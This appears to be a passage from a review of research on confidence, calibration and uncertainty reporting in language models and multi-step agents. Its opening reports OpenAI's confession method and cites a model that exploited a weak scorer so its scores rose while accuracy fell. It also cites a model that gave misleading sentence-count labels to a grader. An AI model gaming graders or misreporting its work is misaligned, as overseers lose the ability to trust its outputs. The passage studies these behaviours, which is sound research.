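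Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), compare the method to an anonymous tip line. A model that breaks a rule can keep any reward it earned by doing so and earn another for reporting it. If the answer and the report shared one reward, admitting a violation could reduce that reward by more than it added.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but these counts were wrong and could mislead a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

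Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, not of violations. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 40% of responses, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

Another experiment deliberately used a weak model to score both the main answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit this scorer in its main answers, so their scores rose while their accuracy, as judged by a stronger evaluator, fell. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI suggests that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge. The experiments were small, and this may not hold for a model that is better at inventing explanations.

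Most failures to confess came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not recognised. A confession can therefore reveal a shortcut the model has information about, but not an error it failed to recognise. OpenAI presents the method as a way to detect bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

### Testing confidence for coherence

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidences are inconsistent with each other. For example, a model that gave 0.7 to both Paris and Lyon as the capital of France would be inconsistent, because the two probabilities add up to more than 1, but it could still be perfectly calibrated over many questions. In July 2026, Matta and colleagues proposed testing confidence for coherence as well as calibration, using a set of measures called C1.

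The first test adds up a model's confidences in the different answers it gives to one question. If only one answer can be right and the answers cover every possibility, the total should be 1. With Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking on factual questions, the total was about 6 for stated confidence and about 5 for P(True). Confidence measured by agreement among samples always passes this test because the shares of samples giving each answer add up to 1.

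Two other tests use two-step questions, such as "Who is the mayor of the capital of Latvia?" The first applies the product rule. The model's confidence in its answer should equal its confidence that the capital is Riga multiplied by its confidence in its answer about Riga's mayor. If these are 0.9 and 0.5, its confidence in the full answer should be 0.45. The second test checks that the model is at least as confident when asked for the mayor of Riga as when asked the full question, because being told the capital should never make the question harder.

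Agreement among samples violated this last rule on 31% of questions, while stated confidence violated it on 4.9%. Stated confidence did better mainly because it was nearly always close to 1, which leaves little room for a violation. A model whose stated confidence is always 1 passes both of the two-step tests, so these tests are useful only alongside the others.

The 31% is also hard to interpret. Matta and colleagues took 16 samples for each question, so the shares vary by chance. If a model's true agreement were 70% on both the full question and the easier one, the full question would get the higher share about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement may not reflect the model's beliefs. But if a system treats these scores as probabilities, its probabilities will be inconsistent whatever the cause.

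Some training that rewards calibration also seems to improve coherence. In tests by Damani and colleagues, the RLCR-trained model's confidences in rival answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA, although the reward involved no comparison between them. On unfamiliar tasks the totals were above 1, but closer to 1 than the RLVR-trained model's.

A model's confidences can be coherent and still wrong. For example, it could give the brain myth a probability of 0.95 and divide the remaining 0.05 among other answers. Requiring confidences to add up to 1 also assumes that there is a single right answer, which is not true of the question about Georgia.

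### Knowledge or the grader's verdict

RLCR rewards a model for predicting the grade its answer will receive. The proof by Damani and colleagues holds for any yes-or-no grade, so the model's best confidence report is the probability that the grader will accept its answer. For HotpotQA, the grader required an exact match with the answer key. If a model is 95% sure of a fact but has only a 70% chance of wording it as the key does, its best report is about 67%, which predicts the grade well but understates the model's confidence in the fact.

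Some of the signal in the trained reports carried over to other subjects and to tasks graded without this matching rule. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.68 on the six other tasks, where a language model or a program for checking mathematics graded the answers.

An accurate confidence report need not come from self-knowledge, because a model could learn to judge its own answers by reading them as an outsider would. The separate classifier predicted correctness from the question and the written solution, without access to the RLVR model's activations. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that read only solutions did about as well as one that also read RLCR's analyses of uncertainty, although smaller classifiers did better with the analyses.

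Damani and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for RLCR's advantage over the classifier on unfamiliar tasks. The advantage might come from information inside the model that is not in the text, or the model may learn a more general skill because its confidence has to keep adjusting as its accuracy changes during training. CoCal's good results with activations do not establish the first explanation, because its separate network also learns from the grader's marks.

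A grader with known errors could help to distinguish what a model knows from what it predicts the grader will accept. Suppose the answer key lists "ten per cent" for the brain question, but other evidence, such as a truth probe and the model's answers in ordinary conversation, suggests that the model represents this claim as false. If the model learns to give the listed answer, RLCR will reward it for stating high confidence in a claim it otherwise rejects.

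## Passing on the reasons for uncertainty in reasoning and agent systems

One calibrated probability can be enough for a person who only has to accept or reject a single answer. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as a search engine. But it uses its earlier results as premises, so at each step it may have to judge how far to trust an earlier result and what to do if it is doubtful.

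### Combining confidence across steps

Suppose an agent takes ten steps that must all be right, and its confidence in each is 95%. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But suppose every step depends on the same premise, such as which of two companies the user meant, and nothing else can go wrong. Then the steps are either all right or all wrong, and the chance that all ten are right is 95%. The ten confidence scores are identical and perfectly calibrated in both cases.

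The table adds two cases. In one, a run never contains more than one error. In the other, a shared premise has a 97% chance of being true, and each step can also fail separately.

| Source of errors | Chance that all ten steps are right | Chance after a check confirms one step |
|---|---|---|
| Never two errors in the same run | 50% | 53% |
| Independent errors | 60% | 63% |
| A shared premise and some separate errors | 79% | 83% |
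| A shared premise only | 95% | 100% |

Based on the step scores alone, the chance that all ten steps are correct could be anywhere between 50% and 95%. The source of the errors also determines what to check. An agent needs to confirm only the shared premise if nothing else can go wrong, but it would have to check all ten steps to be sure if the errors are independent.

Multiplication works in every case if the scores have the right meaning. The chance that all the steps are right is

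P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step 10 | steps 1 to 9)

where each factor after the first is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are. With only a shared premise, these later factors are 1 instead of 0.95. A score of 95% could mean the step's overall chance of being right or its chance if the earlier steps are right, and multiplying is only valid in general for scores with the latter meaning. Even then, the product is one number for the whole run and doesn't show which step to check.

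In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show by counterexample that an agent can be calibrated at every step but not over whole runs. They also derive a limit on the error from multiplying step scores, and this limit depends on how strongly the step errors are correlated. In runs of up to 50 steps by four models, errors at different steps were related, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling results from all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared only late, so Lin and colleagues propose measuring calibration at checkpoints during the run.

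A combined score can look informative when it mostly measures the length of a run. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) multiplied GPT-5.1's step scores to predict which runs would succeed. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks, this gave an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96, depending on the prompt. Replacing every score with a random number between 0 and 1 gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using only the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs were longer, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product. The printed formula takes a root of the product, which should remove most of this effect. With random numbers, the expected value of that root falls only from 0.39 for 10 steps to 0.37 for 50, so the experiment may have used the plain product.

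Agents can make bookings or change databases, and some of these actions are irreversible. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore argues for tracking uncertainty throughout an interaction, not only in the final answer. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports, however, that uncertainty early in a long run cannot predict whether the run will fail. It describes each step by a single number, such as entropy or stated confidence, so a more detailed early signal might still do better.

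According to *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), SAUP gives more weight to the uncertainty of steps that matter more in context, and UProp distinguishes uncertainty that arises at the current step from uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. Both methods estimate how risky a run is, but correcting an earlier choice also requires knowing the alternatives.

### Confidence laundering

The parts of an agent system usually exchange finished outputs, such as a search query, a tool call or a short answer. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* gives the example of an agent choosing among three search queries. In one case the agent assigns them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. If it always sends the most likely query, the search engine receives the same text in both cases, and later steps can't distinguish a firm choice from a near tie.

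The result can be what the paper calls "confidence laundering", in which a doubtful decision takes the form of a clean, valid output and later steps rely on it more than they should. In another of the paper's invented examples, a user asks in which country the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent might pass on a summary stating only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. This summary gives the next step no reason to check which composer the user meant.

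A later step can also re-estimate the risk, for example by looking for sources that contradict the summary. The paper accepts that this is useful but points out that the later step can't tell from the output alone which state of knowledge produced it, just as it can't from a single score. This objection is weaker when the later step also receives the question and the search results, because it can then find the other composer itself.

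### Scores, explanations and activations

To pass on doubt about a decision, an agent has to send what the paper calls a carrier along with it. The carrier can be a score, which is compact but doesn't give the reasons for the doubt. A written explanation can give reasons, but it may omit some, and it adds text that later steps have to process. The paper argues for sending internal activations, either directly or compressed into a few vectors included in the next model's input.

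Its experiment used the small model Qwen-1.5B and questions from HotpotQA. The model answered each question 20 times, each time writing a search query and reading the web results first. The researchers labelled a question "uncertain" if its answers varied widely in meaning, as measured by semantic entropy. A separate classifier then predicted this label from one final answer and one of the carriers.

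| What the classifier received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and activations | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because about 79% of the 600 questions in the paper's breakdown counted as highly uncertain. If the test questions had the same mix, always guessing "uncertain" would have been as accurate as using the written description and more accurate than using the score. The AUROC figures don't depend on the mix in this way, and they support the same ranking of carriers.

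The label was also made by applying a threshold to a single number, the entropy, so a score equal to the entropy would have recovered the label perfectly. The result therefore shows that the activations contained more information about the model's consistency than this particular score did, but not that they would contain more than every possible score. Activations may still need less compute, since they come from one run and the entropy took 20. The experiment did not test whether any carrier led to a better final answer or to the right remedy.

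*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment by the same group, did measure final answers. It divided each task between a source, which sees private evidence and weighs the possible answers, and a receiver, which gets the source's report and then further evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the source read the first third of the passage and the receiver read only the rest. For each possible answer, the LProp report contains a probability and 64 numbers that summarise the model's hidden state when that answer follows the source's prompt. A small trained network revises the report as new evidence arrives.

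On one multiple-choice statistics question, the source gave 92% to option D, which was wrong, and 5% to the correct option, B. A new derivation raised B to 77%, and a check of the derivation raised it to 87%. Reporting only "D, 92%" would not have identified B as the main alternative. The researchers picked this case after seeing the results, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

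The next table gives the number of correct answers with Qwen3-8B. In the comparison with a written summary, the source described its private evidence in at most 128 tokens.

| Task (number of questions) | Before the update | Probabilities only | Written summary | Probabilities and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (1,000) | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no reasoning (480) | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
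| MMLU mathematics (314) | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA (512) | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

Activations gave the best result on all four tasks, but the written summary came close. Activations produced 126 more correct answers in total than probabilities alone, and the summary produced 91 more. On BoolQ, activations beat the summary by 15 answers. Some of that difference may be chance, because two separately trained versions of LProp in the same paper scored 831 and 840 on those questions.

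The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of passing on doubts from that of passing on evidence. The summary described facts that the receiver could not see, and the activations probably carried some of the same facts. The results support passing on the basis for an answer, but measuring the value of the doubts alone would require a comparison with a report that lists only the doubts.

Using activations does reduce processing. On BoolQ, LProp used an average of 578 tokens per question, compared with 4,733 for AUQ, a method that stores written confidence reports and has the model reconsider doubtful steps. These counts exclude training, and LProp was trained on 4,096 BoolQ questions. LProp also requires access to hidden states, which closed commercial systems don't usually provide. A developer has to retrain the network for each new model, because vectors from one model generally don't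 work with another.

People can't read the vectors either. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* recommends adding a readable summary when a person has to inspect the system. But the summary may leave out something the vectors convey, and its reader couldn't tell. Text alone performed almost as well as activations on these four tasks, so an operator who needs to audit an agent's decisions could reasonably prefer text.

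### Separate scores for truth, indeterminacy and falsity

A readable report can also have several numbers, as in Florentin Smarandache's neutrosophic logic, which gives each statement separate scores between 0 and 1 for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so strong evidence on both sides can produce high scores for both truth and falsity. A complete lack of evidence can produce (0, 1, 0).

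In *From Scalars to Tensors*, Tony Mason gave five models from different companies one statement for each of five kinds of uncertainty. He repeated each request five times.

| Kind of uncertainty | Statement |
|---|---|
| Paradox | "This sentence is false." |
| Unknowable fact | "The number of stars in the universe is even." |
| Vagueness | A man 1.75 metres tall is therefore tall. |
| Moral conflict | Lying to save an innocent life is both right and wrong. |
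| Future event | "It will rain in New York tomorrow." |

The models used the scores in different ways. For the paradox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave (0.5, 1, 0.5), DeepSeek V3 always gave (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and Llama 4 Maverick always gave (0, 1, 0). A later step that received one of these reports would need to know which model wrote it. The prompt also affected the scores, which added up to more than 1 in 84% of answers when the prompt allowed it, and to exactly 1 in every answer when the prompt required it.

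Mistral Medium 3.1 usually gave (0, 1, 0) for both the paradox and the number of stars, although the number of stars is either even or odd and merely can't be counted, while the paradox has no consistent answer. Mason therefore asked the models to add a list of "declared losses", stating what they could not evaluate, why, and how much it mattered. He then compared the lists for the two statements using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists together.

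| Model | Total difference between the scores | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.540 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.340 | 0.070 |

Mistral's average scores for the two statements were identical, but its output included self-reference as a reason for the paradox and the impossibility of an exact count for the statement about stars. Mason concludes that the model internally makes a distinction that the three scores can't represent.

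### Kind of uncertainty or subject

The low word overlap doesn't establish this conclusion, because each kind of uncertainty had only one statement, and each statement was about a different subject. An explanation about a self-referring sentence and one about stars would share few words even if the model didn't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty.

A better test would keep the subject the same and vary the kind of uncertainty. Alongside the statement about tomorrow's rain, it could include "It rained on the site of New York on 1 March 3000 BC", which nobody can find out, and "Drizzle counts as rain", which is vague. It would also need several statements of each kind on different subjects. If the reasons depend on the kind of uncertainty, the explanations for two unknowable facts should have more in common than the explanations for an unknowable fact and a vague claim about the same subject.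 Shared words are a crude measure of this, as Mason acknowledges, because two texts can express the same idea in different words.

Mason ran further tests to check whether the models were only filling in a form. When he gave three of them obvious truths such as 2 + 2 = 4, average indeterminacy was 0.03, compared with 0.74 for the original statements, and the average severity of the most serious loss was 0.10, compared with 0.74. The models still listed about two losses per answer because the prompt required at least one. The severity ratings were therefore more informative than the number of losses.

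Mason also used a plain prompt to ask the models only for limitations, uncertainties or difficulties in judging each statement. All ten themes from the structured reports appeared again, in every model and every repetition. Mason takes this as evidence that the format organises an assessment the models can already make. An ordinary written explanation can therefore convey the same reasons, but software can sort and compare the structured entries.

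The reasons a model gives for its uncertainty may describe the statement rather than the model's own state. For example, anyone can tell from the text that nobody has counted the stars. Eight themes also appeared in the reports of all five models. A question about Adam Kalai's birthday would be a stricter test, because one model may know the date and another may not, and accurate reports would then have to differ.

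### Separate signals in use

One good score may be enough to decide whether to withhold a finished answer. In another part of their study, Shi and colleagues trained a small network to combine hidden states and token probabilities into a single estimate of the risk that an agent's final answer was wrong. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, withholding the 30% of answers with the highest estimated risk meant that 83.4% of the rest were correct. Using semantic entropy instead, calculated from ten additional runs, gave 80.6%. On StrategyQA the two methods were almost equal, at 74.7% and 74.5%.

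Whether a system should ask for clarification depends on why it is uncertain, since a question to the user helps mainly when the request leaves something out. Some designs therefore give each cause of uncertainty its own score. One proposed design has five scores, for chance, missing knowledge, missing context, disagreement about values and unfamiliar inputs. It has not been tested in experiments, and nobody has shown that a model can estimate the five quantities separately.

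Matsnev tested a version in which the agent gives two separate scores at each step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the user's request is. If the incompleteness score is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification. Matsnev compared this version with two prompts that elicit only confidence in the action. One discards the confidence after each step, and the other keeps it in the agent's history.

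The tests used five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, on online shopping and ALFWorld household tasks. Matsnev removed details, such as the colour of a shirt or the object to move, from half the requests. An agent that asked about an incomplete request then received the full version. The table averages his results over the five models. F1 combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests it asked about.

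| Average over five models | One score, discarded | One score, kept | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: F1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Shopping: right decision on whether to ask | 32% | 29% | 49% |
| Shopping: tasks completed | 10.0% | 7.9% | 10.3% |
| Household: F1 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Household: right decision on whether to ask | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| Household: tasks completed | 41.2% | 41.1% | 37.3% |

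The prompt with two scores had the highest average F1 on both sets. With half the requests incomplete, however, an agent that always asked would have an F1 of about 0.67 and make the right decision half the time. The two-score prompt's F1 was lower than that for shopping and about the same for household tasks. Its decisions about when to ask were clearly better than chance only on household tasks.

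The gain may also come from the instructions rather than the separate score. The two-score prompt instructs the agent to be meticulous, to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option, and to ask whenever the score reaches the threshold. The other prompts only instruct the agent to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous. A fair comparison would give all the agents the same detailed instructions and vary only whether they had to write the separate score.

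Better decisions about asking did not reliably help the agents finish their tasks. On the household tasks, GLM-4.7's success rate rose from 64.7% with the discarded score to 68.9% with two scores, but DeepSeek's fell from 54.0% to 22.9%. Across all five benchmarks, including three with complete requests, average success was 28.6% with the discarded score, 27.8% with the kept score and 27.0% with two scores. With about 2,500 runs per prompt, differences this small could be due to chance. Matsnev attributes the decline to what he calls capability dilution. In some failed runs, the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and little about the task itself.

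The additional score did not eliminate overconfidence either. GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate with every prompt on every benchmark, and its expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

Matsnev expects better results from training than from longer prompts. He cites SAGE-Agent, in which training with a reward that takes the model's certainty into account raised the clarification accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 36.5% to 65.2%. The gain reflects the whole training procedure, so the contribution of the certainty signal is unclear.
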